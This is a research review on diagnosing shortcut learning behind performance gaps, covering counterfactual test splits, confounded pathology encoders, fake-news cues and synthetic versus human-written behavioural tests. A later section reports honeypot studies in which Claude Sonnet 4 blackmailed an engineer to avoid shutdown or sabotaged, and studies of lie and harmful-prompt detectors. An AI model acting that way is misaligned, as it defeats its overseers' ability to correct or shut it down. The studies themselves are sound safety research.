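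Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained their results by comparing their selected subsets with random subsets and with the hardest items. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full source. For 10,000 toxic comments, the correlation was −0.88 on the selected items and 0.99 on the hardest ones. For 10,000 X-rays, it was −0.99 on the selected items and −0.37 on the hardest ones. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain these results. The evidence is weaker for the 800 VLCS photographs, where the correlations of −0.33 on the selected items and −0.23 on the hardest ones are within sampling error of each other, though smaller VLCS subsets show a clearer difference.

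The paper describes the correlation on the hardest items as near zero and cites this as evidence against label noise too. For the smallest subsets, the correlation is often exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every item wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. But some larger sets of hard items have negative correlations, down to −0.51 for 500 tissue images from hospital 5.

Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation directly. On a two-class task, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 10% on mislabelled items, while one with a true accuracy of 70% scores about 30%. Better models do worse on such items, which is the pattern OODSelect searches for. The comparison with the hardest items doesn't rule this out.

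Another experiment in the paper is better evidence against mislabelling. The researchers tested vision-language models, which had no specific training on these tasks, on the selected images. Models that did better on the training source also did better on the selected images, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image dataset. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better models should have done worse on them. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that these models may have seen the public datasets during training. A model that had memorised the labels could match the wrong ones too.

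Differences in labelling rules are harder to exclude because the X-ray collections used for training and testing had different annotation guidelines. The better a model learns the training source's rule, the more often it will be marked wrong where the other hospital's rule conflicts with it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also shows that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation doesn't by itself identify a spurious cue.

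The selected items contain some clues to the cause. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. This fits a shortcut based on daylight, though a model may also fail on infrared pictures because they are unfamiliar. Among the X-rays, 39% of the selected subset had no finding, compared with 38% overall, so a change in label balance doesn't explain the reversal. The diagnosis "Pleural Other" was somewhat more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%, but this small difference doesn't show which image feature misled the models.

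The researchers also had AI models describe how the selected images differed from the rest. One description for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that this approach gave inconsistent results. Blind relabelling of a few hundred selected and unselected items would be a better next step, because it would show whether wrong or conflicting labels are more common in the selected subset.

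## Testing reliance on a cue directly

The size of a gap depends on how far cue agreement falls between two sources, and most pairs of sources differ in other ways too. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the cue agreement themselves and keeping the test items otherwise the same. Harder items, new topics and different labelling rules then can't explain a change in score.

### Matched, balanced and reversed splits

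Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six small open language models in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They mainly aimed to remove existing shortcuts, but the models' scores before removal are a good test of reliance.

In the first task, a model reads a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The cue is a final sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution, which is "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect". The rest were split evenly between the other two opinions. In the second task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. The cue is gender. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of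 the paralegals were women.

Matton and colleagues made three versions of each test set:

- The **matched** split has the same link between cue and label as the training data.
- In the **balanced** split, each value of the cue is equally common in both classes, so the cue doesn't help.
- The **reversed** split swaps the proportions for the two classes, so the cue suggests the wrong label 95% of the time.

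All three contain the same 2,600 solutions or 582 biographies, half from each class. The table gives the average ROC-AUC of the six models. The first row is calculated from the number of items of each kind.

| | Maths, matched | Maths, balanced | Maths, reversed | Biographies, matched | Biographies, balanced | Biographies, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only the cue | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
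| Trained with the cue | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

On mathematics, the models trained with the cue scored almost the same as a rule that uses only the cue and ignores the solution. Item difficulty cannot explain this, because a model that finds the items too hard drops towards 0.5, while these models ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one about 94% of the time. On the biographies, the models did much better than the cue-only rule on the balanced and reversed splits, so they also used the content.

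The results probably differ between the tasks because grading mathematics was hard for these models. Even after training on balanced data, they scored only about 0.70, so the user's opinion was by far the best predictor. For the biographies, the content predicted the label about as well as gender did.

The last row shows that, on mathematics, the models already followed the user's opinion before Matton and colleagues fine-tuned them. The test therefore finds a shortcut but can't show that the fine-tuning data caused it. On the biographies, the same models hardly relied on gender before fine-tuning, so most of that reliance must have come from fine-tuning.

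Showing that a model relies on a cue does not establish that the cue is spurious. A competent user's opinion, for example, is some evidence that a solution is right. But the model's instructions in this experiment were to judge the reasoning and the final answer, so it is reasonable to treat the opinion as irrelevant.

### Cue-following rates

The *cue-following rate* is a more direct measure. It is how often the model gives the cue's label on items where the cue and the content point to different labels.

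The cue and the content conflict on 2,470 of the 2,600 items in the reversed mathematics split. The models trained with the cue got 5.9% of all items right, or about 153, and up to 130 of those could be items without a conflict. The models therefore followed the cue on 94% to 99% of the conflicting items. The same calculation for the biographies, where accuracy was 29.2%, gives 69% to 75%.

We have to compare these rates with a baseline because, with only two classes, every mistake on a conflicting item counts as following the cue, whatever caused it. The models trained on balanced data were wrong on about 43% of the reversed mathematics items and 15% of the reversed biographies. Relative to those models, training with the cue lowered accuracy by 51 points on mathematics and 56 on biographies. The raw following rate was much higher on mathematics mostly because the models were bad at mathematics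 anyway, not because the cue had a much stronger effect there.

The rate of answers that match the cue is more informative when there are many classes, because a wrong answer doesn't have to match the cue. If an image classifier labels a plane over the sea "ship", the background is a likely reason. If it labels the plane "bird", the picture may just be hard to recognise.

It is better still to measure reliance itself, by comparing the model's answers to two versions of the same item that differ only in the cue. Matton and colleagues express it as the change in log odds, averaged over items. They also derive how large the change should be for a model that has learned its training data perfectly, provided that the cue and the content are unrelated within each class. Write Y for the label, and s and s′ for two values of the cue. Then

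change in log odds = ln[P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] − ln[P(s′ | Y = 1) / P(s′ | Y = 0)].

If s is "woman", s′ is "man" and Y = 1 means "paralegal", the two ratios are 0.95/0.05 and 0.05/0.95, and the change is about 5.9, which is enough to raise the model's probability of "paralegal" from 5% to 95%. Relying this heavily on gender is the best strategy for the training data, so better training on the same data would not remove it.

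### Edits that change more than the cue

The main objection to these tests is that an edit may change the right answer. Mathematics problems avoid this because the edit replaces only the user's opinion and doesn't change the solution. The problem is harder to avoid in biographies, where one detail can be evidence of both gender and occupation. For example, removing a person's membership of a women's bar association to hide her gender also removes evidence that she is an attorney.

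Matton and colleagues had one language model change names, pronouns and other signs of gender while leaving everything else unchanged, and a second model judge each result. They also ran automatic checks, such as whether the length had changed too much, and discarded the edits that failed. This should catch clumsy edits, though the two models may miss the same subtle changes in meaning.

Edited text may also read unnaturally, and a model may do worse on it for that reason alone. This problem is more likely to affect the reversed split than the matched one. The counts in the paper imply that at least 228 of the 291 biographies in each class needed a change of gender for the reversed split, compared with at least 33 for the matched split. Matton and colleagues edited equal numbers in both classes, so a model should not be able to infer the label from traces of editing, but the edits could still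 have lowered the reversed score.

The models trained on balanced data give a rough estimate of how much the editing itself lowered scores. They were tested on the same edited biographies, and their ROC-AUC fell by only 0.02 between the matched and reversed splits, compared with 0.72 for the models trained with the cue. The comparison is imperfect because the balanced training set probably contained more edited biographies, which may have made those models more tolerant of them. A sham edit, such as replacing one woman's name with another's, would be a useful further control. If sham edits barely change the answers and gender edits change them a lot, awkward wording is unlikely to explain the drop.

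### Training with increasing degrees of confounding

Matton and colleagues also varied the strength of the link in training. As the main proportion rose from 50% to 75% and then 95%, ROC-AUC on the reversed split fell from 0.706 to 0.380 and then 0.062 on mathematics, and from 0.949 to 0.878 and then 0.271 on biographies. Because each reversed split mirrors its own training data, the cue misleads on more test items as the training link gets stronger. Scores would therefore fall even if reliance stayed the same, so these drops alone do not show that reliance grew.

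Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, avoid this by changing only the training data. They study encoders, models that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers. They train a simple linear classifier on each encoder's output to predict a biological label, such as tumour or normal tissue. The cue is the hospital, because each hospital's staining and scanning leave visible traces in the image.

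Their procedure, which they took from an earlier benchmark called PathoROB, goes as follows:

1. Build a series of training sets in which the link between hospital and biological label grows from none to complete. Keep the total size and the number of images from each class and each hospital the same.
2. Train a classifier on each set.
3. Test every classifier on the same balanced images from the training hospitals.
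4. Test every classifier on images from hospitals that are not in the training data.

They measure the link between hospital and label with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the hospital determines the label. With two equally common classes and two equally common hospitals, V = 2c − 1, where c is the cue agreement in training. The 95% agreement in the biography experiment corresponds to a V of 0.9.

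Grisi and colleagues treat the balanced test on the training hospitals as the main measure of susceptibility to shortcuts. They think the test on new hospitals measures a mixture of reliance on the cue and general ability to transfer. This seems right, because a new hospital has its own stains and scanners. If a classifier has learned to associate a particular scanner with tumour, an unfamiliar scanner may make it more likely to predict tumour, less likely, or neither.

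#### Correcting for chance

To compare encoders, PathoROB divides the score each one loses as V rises by its starting score. By that measure, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 are both losses of about 17%. But guessing on a two-class task gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the first classifier has lost all of its advantage over guessing, while the second has lost about a third.

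Grisi and colleagues therefore divide by the part of the starting score that is above chance:

g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) / (a(0) − chance),

where a(V) is balanced accuracy after training with a link of strength V. For the two falls, g is −1.00 and −0.35. They then average g over the whole range of V from 0 to 1 and call the result *normalised integrated performance degradation*.

The table gives this average for four encoders on prostate biopsies. The training data came from two hospitals, and the new source was a separate collection of 324 biopsies.

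| Encoder | Balanced test, training hospitals | New source |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

MOOZY's score on the new source rose on average as the training data became more confounded, while its balanced score on the training hospitals fell. Someone who tested only on the new source would have missed the drop.

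The chance-corrected measure is better in principle, but it is too noisy to rank encoders when the starting score is close to chance. Prov-GigaPath's balanced accuracy on the new source was only 0.548 before any confounding, which is 4.8 points above chance. The older measure shows a loss of 1.2%, which makes the encoder look robust, and the corrected one shows 10.7%. But 10.7% of 4.8 points is about half a point of accuracy, or fewer than two of the 324 biopsies.

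In a larger comparison of 20 encoders on three image collections, Grisi and colleagues related these losses to how each encoder arranges images. They measured whether an image lies closer to the same kind of tissue from another hospital or to different tissue from the same hospital. This measure predicted losses well on the balanced test, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93, and less well on the new-hospital test, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85. The correlations may be weaker at new hospitals because other problems of transfer also contribute to the losses there. However, the new-hospital test sets were also smaller, which makes scores noisier and would weaken the correlations too.

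Graded confounding measures how readily a kind of model learns a shortcut that researchers put in its training data. It doesn't show whether a classifier already in use relies on one. To find out, the classifier's developers would need to know how strongly the cue and the label were linked in the real training data, or test the finished classifier on balanced items.

### Training on the cue alone

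A quicker test is to give a model only the suspected cue, or only part of each input, and see how well it does. Verma trained a classifier on only the subject field of the ISOT fake-news corpus, and it reached an F1 of 1.000 with a vocabulary of nine words, because no subject label occurs in both classes.

Any model that receives the subject field can get a perfect score without using the article's text. However, most of Verma's models did not receive the field, so they cannot have used it directly. The test shows that the data contain a shortcut, but it does not show that a particular model used it.

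The name of the Reuters agency is a similar case. It appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that calls an article fake unless it contains the name would have an F1 of about 0.996. That is slightly better than the 0.9935 that Verma's logistic regression reached on the full, uncleaned text. The regression's score alone doesn't show whether it relied heavily on the name or used the many other differences between the classes.

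Partial-input tests are most convincing when the missing part is necessary for the right answer. In natural language inference, the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Verma notes that earlier researchers trained models on the hypothesis alone, and these models did much better than chance, so the wording of the hypotheses must have contained clues to the labels. The test is less conclusive for news headlines, because a headline can contain real evidence that a story is false. Verma's classifier reached an F1 of 0.927 from titles alone, but nobody knows how high a classifier could score from titles without shortcuts.

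The same difficulty affects another of Verma's tests, in which training on 543 labelled articles was enough to reach an F1 of 0.933. Learning from so few examples suggests that the signal is simple, but some genuine signals are also simple.

A poor score on partial input does not show that the data is free of shortcut cues, because a cue may lie in the relation between two parts of the input. For example, if entailed hypotheses tend to repeat words from their premises, a model that sees only one of the two sentences can't detect the repetition.

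The presence of a cue also does not determine how much a model will use it. Grisi and colleagues could recover the hospital from all 20 encoders with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.91 on one collection of lymph-node images, yet the encoders differed widely in how strongly the hospital shaped their arrangement of the images. The encoders that made the hospital easiest to recover also tended to be the least robust. But because the hospital could be recovered from every encoder, finding it in one would not by itself have identified the least robust ones.

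### Deleting the cue and training again

The opposite approach is to remove the cue from the data, train a new model and see how much the score drops. When Verma removed the Reuters name from the uncleaned ISOT articles, F1 dropped only from 0.9935 to 0.9886. Removing duplicate articles as well lowered it to 0.9814.

A small drop like this does not show that the first classifier ignored the Reuters name. The second classifier could learn other differences between the classes instead, and these were nearly as good. Deleting the name only at test time would reveal more about the first classifier, although the altered articles would be unlike anything in its training data.

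Verma then deleted individual words, starting with those that had the largest weights in the classifier, along with every word pair that contained them. The paper implies that Verma refitted the classifier on what remained.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9814 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Verma concludes that the shortcut is a whole style of writing and not a handful of words. The classifier certainly has many substitutes for any word it loses, but 1,000 deletions still quadrupled its shortfall from a perfect score. More importantly, a classifier that had learned many genuine signs of falsehood would also decline slowly as its words disappeared, so the experiment shows that the signal is spread over many words but not that it is spurious. The evidence that it is spurious comes from the way the corpus was built, with no publisher in both classes, and from the kinds of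 words that carry the most weight.

A diffuse style is a problem for all the tests based on editing, because there is no list of words to remove or swap. A language model could rewrite every article in one neutral style, but it might also remove exaggerations that are real evidence that a story is false. It is safer to collect real and fake articles from the same publishers, or at least in the same style, which gives a balanced split without any editing. Verma cites earlier work in which detectors based on style got much worse once the source of a text was no longer correlated with whether it was true.

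### Unsuspected cues and disagreement between benchmarks

Most of these tests require someone to name the cue in advance, a limitation that Matton et al. and Grisi et al. acknowledge. A negative result applies only to the cue tested. If deleting the legal footer doesn't change a spam filter's verdicts, the filter may still rely on the format of the sender's address.

Researchers can find candidate cues by looking for large word weights, items that are unusually hard for models trained on one source, and subsets on which better models do worse. They can then confirm or reject a candidate by editing new items. If they test a cue on the same items they used to find it, they will tend to overestimate its effect.

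Many researchers use ready-made benchmarks with known cues instead. In Waterbirds, for example, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. The standard score is accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and background.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published benchmark results for methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues. Which methods worked often depended on the benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on the two were negatively correlated overall. Scores varied about equally among methods on both benchmarks, so the mismatch was not caused by one of them having become too easy to separate the methods.

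Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must produce unequal accuracy across groups. Different methods must get different scores. Finally, benchmarks on which the cue causes a similar amount of difficulty should rank the methods similarly.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on the rarer groups, which discourages it from using the cue. K is the logarithm of the probability that the second model gives to the right labels in the worst group, divided by the probability that the first model gives to them. A high K means discouraging the cue helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The extra weighting lowered that probability on NICO++, so the low worst-group accuracy there (38% even for the best method) probably comes more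 from hard images than from the cue. Low worst-group accuracy, like a gap between sources, can therefore reflect harder data rather than reliance on a cue.

One benchmark, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, a text dataset, failed only the third, but that result is less certain. Bell and colleagues say K is not comparable between the base models they used for text and for images, yet only one other benchmark was text, so most of MultiNLI's comparisons must have been with image benchmarks.

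They advise choosing a method using the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This rule gave the best or joint-best result of the three selection rules they compared in five of eight trials, though usually by a small margin.

The disagreement is about how methods rank, so it does not undermine a controlled test of one model and one cue, but it makes generalising from one cue to another risky. Before fine-tuning, the six models that Matton and colleagues tested followed the user's opinion on mathematics almost completely but relied little on gender in the biographies, so a single score for "reliance on shortcuts" would have described them badly.

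## Gaps between generated and human-written tests of trained behaviour

Developers also train language models to behave in certain ways, such as admitting uncertainty or refusing to flatter the user. They often fine-tune on examples that another language model wrote, because such examples are cheap. The trained model may then score well on new items from the same generator but worse on items that people wrote. Concluding that the model learned a shortcut requires the same five premises as before, but generated text and automated grading create new ways for those premises to be false.

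Training and test items from one generator can be very similar. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) prompts a language model to write one perfect example, with a question, a response that shows a concept such as gratitude, and a response that shows the opposite. This example is the "style and logic anchor" for the rest of the dataset, which the researchers split into 70 training questions and 30 test questions. If a model learned to respond to the anchor's style, its score on the test questions would probably not reveal this.

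Human-written items usually differ from generated ones in several ways at once. People leave out details, ask two things in one message and change the subject halfway through. A generator that has to write an unanswerable question will probably make the missing information easy to notice, whereas people may disagree about whether a real question has an answer. Human-written items can therefore be longer and more ambiguous, and harder even for a model that has not learned a shortcut.

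Testing the model on items from a second generator helps narrow down the cause of a drop. If the second generator gets the same instructions and topics, its items should be about as clear and explicit as the first generator's but phrased differently. A drop on these items suggests that the model depends on the first generator's phrasing. If the score drops only on human-written items, the cause is more likely to be something both generators' items share, which could be clear wording or some other cue.

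*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) trains a detector of machine-written text on one combination of prompt, generator and dataset, then changes one of the three at a time. Researchers studying a trained behaviour could do the same, and then have people write items on the same topics. The main difference between the generated and human-written sets would then be the writing itself.

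### Phrasing that signals the wanted behaviour

A high score on items like the training examples doesn't show which rule the model learned. The AI developer Anthropic trained models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences with different values, then fine-tuned the models on identical examples of those preferences. The models expressed different values on new subjects, such as literature and transport. More questions about cheese would probably not have revealed this difference.

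A model trained on generated data may learn to show the behaviour whenever an item sounds like the training examples. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a related effect in models that had no special training for the experiment. When answerable true-or-false questions also offered the option "Unknown", accuracy fell by 19.8 points. But when a separate model tried to infer the right answer from the written reasoning, its failure rate rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. The reasoning was almost as informative as before, so the option itself seems to have triggered many of the abstentions.

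A model that abstains because of a question's style would still score well on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. Researchers therefore also need similar-looking questions that the model should answer. *UCPO* (2026) uses synthetic labels to train models to express uncertainty, and tests them on sets that contain both kinds of question. The makers of two of these sets created unanswerable questions by removing necessary context from answerable ones. This gives both kinds much the same style, so a model can't score well by relying on style alone.

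The right control items depend on the behaviour. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to resist a user who states a preference for a wrong answer. The training questions come from three collections and the test questions from MMLU, but the user's suggestion takes a similar form in both. The test therefore covers new questions but doesn't show whether the model resists subtler pressure. Unmodified MMLU questions check whether the model has lost general ability. They contain no user opinions, so a model that rejects every opinion could still do well on them, but it would do badly on questions where the user suggests the right answer.

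Using the same generator for training and test data does not guarantee a high score. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models try to prove mathematical statements that a language model has altered to make them false. For training, the paper used the same process, without the final human check, to alter half of about 15,000 problems, and fine-tuned a small model on a selection from the resulting data. The rate of sycophantic answers fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. A tenth of the training problems were valid, and the model's score for solving problems rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, so it had not simply learned to reject more problems.

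Researchers can also rewrite the same items in a more natural style. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did this with 371 role-playing prompts, choosing rewrites that sounded more like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

These shifts may not come from style alone. In the example Xiong and colleagues give, the original prompt has the model play an employee who wants to spread rumours and must answer a colleague's question. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on spreading them. A model has more reason to refuse the second request, whatever its style. The researchers checked by hand that all the rewrites had the same intent as the originals, but two prompts can share an intent and still set different tasks, as these do.

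### Who writes the test and who grades it

A model may do better on text it wrote, even without training on that text. *Silencer* (2025) compares models' relative performance on benchmarks they generated and on human-annotated ones. On average, their relative performance was higher on the benchmarks they generated, by 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. Three models each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. The researchers compared each model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. An independent automatic measure graded the translations in one condition, and the model that wrote the original texts graded them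 in the other.

| Places gained on its own benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model wrote the texts and graded | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Half a place is a large advantage when there are only three ranks. Grading accounted for most of that advantage for Claude but very little for GPT-4.1, so replacing the grader would not fix every benchmark.

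Texts from the same model also resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. Xu and colleagues expect these patterns to be much weaker in languages such as English, where models write more varied text, so the figures may overstate the problem for most behavioural tests. But they found a similar bias on open-ended chat tasks.

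When a developer uses a model to write training examples for itself or a closely related model, the model being trained may do better on the generated test than on the human-written one even before fine-tuning. That part of the gap can't come from a shortcut learned during fine-tuning. Scoring the original model on both tests would show how large that part is.

The grader can also create a gap by making more mistakes on one source. A model trained on generated examples might answer a generated question with "I do not have enough information to determine this" and a casual human-written one with "not sure, maybe 1987?" If the grader counts only the formal answer as admitting uncertainty, the model will seem to admit uncertainty less often on human-written items.

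A simple control is to keep the responses and change the grader. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which studies models that learn behaviours such as naming owls as their favourite animal, used two models from other families to regrade 4,800 stored responses and found comparable rates of the trained behaviour. However, a preference for owls is easier to recognise than a polite hedge or mild flattery, so graders that agree on it may still disagree on subtler behaviours.

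A still better check is to have people grade a blinded sample from each source and compare the automated grader's error rates between sources. Xiong and colleagues had two people check 500 responses and found very high agreement with the automated grader (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But an overall figure can hide a difference in error rates between two sets of prompts.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

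*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which success on tests similar to the training data carried over poorly. The researchers tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give an AI a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude wrote thousands of training scenarios with a similar structure, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on responses in which the AI behaved well.

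Training on ordinary good responses reduced misconduct on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%. When Claude wrote the responses under extra instructions about ethics, which the researchers removed before training, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. The amount of data can't explain most of the difference between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar to these when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

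The researchers also used a broader automated assessment that did not resemble the training scenarios. They report that training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. Training on a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, matched the best honeypot results with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and produced the best overall result on the broader assessment. Two models can therefore score about the same on the honeypots and still behave differently elsewhere.

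This is good evidence that the honeypot score overstated how well the behaviour transferred, but it doesn't identify a spurious cue. The broader assessment covers other kinds of misconduct, and the model may have learned a sensible rule that applies only to situations like blackmail and sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues did not match the two tests on difficulty or length. They also give no result for a target-trained reference, meaning a model trained on scenarios from the broader assessment.

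In one direct test of a cue, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often on a version of the sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so the model's good behaviour relied partly on a spurious cue. However, the model had not yet been trained on the honeypot scenarios, so the result reflects its earlier training.

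### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

In a spring 2026 project, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of a dataset with the same questions, format and phrasing but different wrong answers. They used self-report fine-tuning, a method from *Spilling the Beans* (2025) in which a model sees an answer to a factual question and must then say whether it was true. In one version, the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made itself. In the other, they were answers it had never given in ten attempts.

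In the main test, a system prompt told the model to argue for an answer already in the conversation and to conceal any error. A questioner then asked whether the answer was truthful. The score was the rate of confession when the answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right, so a model that confessed to everything would score zero.

The model trained on its own mistakes had done well on the original kind of task, but on this test it scored 5 points, about the same as before training. The model trained on outside answers scored 48. The test had only 100 questions, about half of them with wrong answers, so each score could be off by up to about 20 points, but the 43-point difference between the models is too large to be mostly noise. Harder items can't explain the difference either, because both models were given the same test.

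The model trained on outside answers transferred better, but the training had a serious side effect. On separate factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, this model got 48% wrong, compared with 11% for the other version. The test of confessions alone would not have detected these errors.

Chaurasia and colleagues also tested whether the model's belief in its own mistakes explained the poor transfer. They made two training sets with questions of equal difficulty, one with wrong answers the model rarely gave and one with wrong answers it often gave. The resulting models did almost equally well on a later test of admitting hidden goals, so strength of belief is probably not the main explanation. But the researchers matched difficulty between the training sets, not between the original task and the later tests, so we can't tell from their results how much of each model's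 drop came from harder items. They used one model and mostly one random seed.

### Detectors of harmful prompts and lies

The evidence about surface cues is more direct for *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. As in ISOT, each class came from a different collection, so a probe could succeed by recognising how the collections were written. The probes scored above 98% on prompts from the same sources, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two new collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

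The new test sets contained only one class each, so these scores depend heavily on the threshold. On Dolly, a collection of harmless prompts, the same probes were right 79% to 95% of the time, which suggests that they labelled most unfamiliar text harmless. But 9 of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. That could not happen if the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, so a misplaced threshold is at most part of the explanation.

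Harder items probably don't explain the drop. Probes trained on HarmBench or AdvBench scored at least 98.6% on held-out items from the same collections, although shortcuts may have raised these scores too. More convincingly, three of the language models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in each collection when asked directly. The prompts therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but the probes didn't use it.

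Wang and colleagues then separated phrasing from content. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the classifications depended strongly on phrasing. The paraphrases changed many features of the phrasing at once, so it is less clear which ones mattered. The researchers also tested harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

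*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in detectors of lies by language models. Earlier work had often trained detectors on lies that the model did not produce itself, so Hopkins and colleagues used pressure and role-play to get models to contradict what they had said in a neutral setting. Fine-tuning raised ROC-AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the fine-tuned detectors scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Premise 1 holds because the score was ROC-AUC and lies made up half of the items in every case.

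The labels are less reliable. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with fuller information, and 46% changed for one form of sycophancy. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving raise the same problem for models trained to lie. Many of these models cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so there may have been no lie for a detector to find.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, because surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Their printed examples support this. In one, the truthful transcript describes a strong chess program, while the lying transcript includes a threat to delete the program if it plays too well. A detector could separate the two without reading the answer. Testing a detector on the prompts alone would show how often this works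 across the dataset.

None of these studies estimates how much of its gap comes from harder items and how much from reliance on a cue. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they have evidence on both. But they measured the effect of phrasing using edited prompts from the training source, and did not estimate how often the same phrasing occurs in the other collections, which is needed to calculate how much of the gap the phrasing explains.

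### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model on generated questions so that it says when a question has no answer. The generator began most of the unanswerable questions with "I've always wondered" and few of the answerable ones. This phrase has no bearing on whether a question has an answer, so it is a spurious cue. The developer fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on human-written questions instead. All the scores below are for unanswerable questions.

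| Training questions | Test questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 94% |
| Generated | Human-written | 70% |
| Human-written | Human-written | 80% |

The gap is 24 points. The in-domain difference accounts for 14 of them (94 − 80), which leaves a target drop of 10 points, the amount by which the first model scores below the copy.

The opening occurs in 90% of the generated test questions and 60% of the human-written ones. When the developer adds it to the human-written questions that lack it, the model's score on those questions rises by 20 points. Adding it to a random three quarters of them would change 30% of all the human-written questions and bring the opening's frequency to 90%. The overall score should then rise by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points, to 76%. The opening therefore accounts for about 6 of the remaining 10 points, and 4 are unexplained.

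The 24-point gap can show shortcut learning only if it reflects a real difference in behaviour. The grader must be equally accurate on both sets of responses, and the people who labelled the questions must have used the same definition of "unanswerable". Since every question in the table is unanswerable, label balance can't affect the scores.

Using the copy as a reference assumes that it had as many training examples as the first model, of similar quality, and that the human-written questions have no spurious cues of their own. Even if 80% is a fair reference, the 14-point gap doesn't measure only difficulty, because the opening and any other giveaways contributed to the 94%.

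The calculation assumes that the 20-point effect comes from the opening itself and not from another result of the edit, such as a longer question. The developer can check this by adding a different opening of the same length. The calculation also assumes that the copy would still score 80% on the edited questions. If the opening also helped the copy, the target drop would shrink by less than 6 points.

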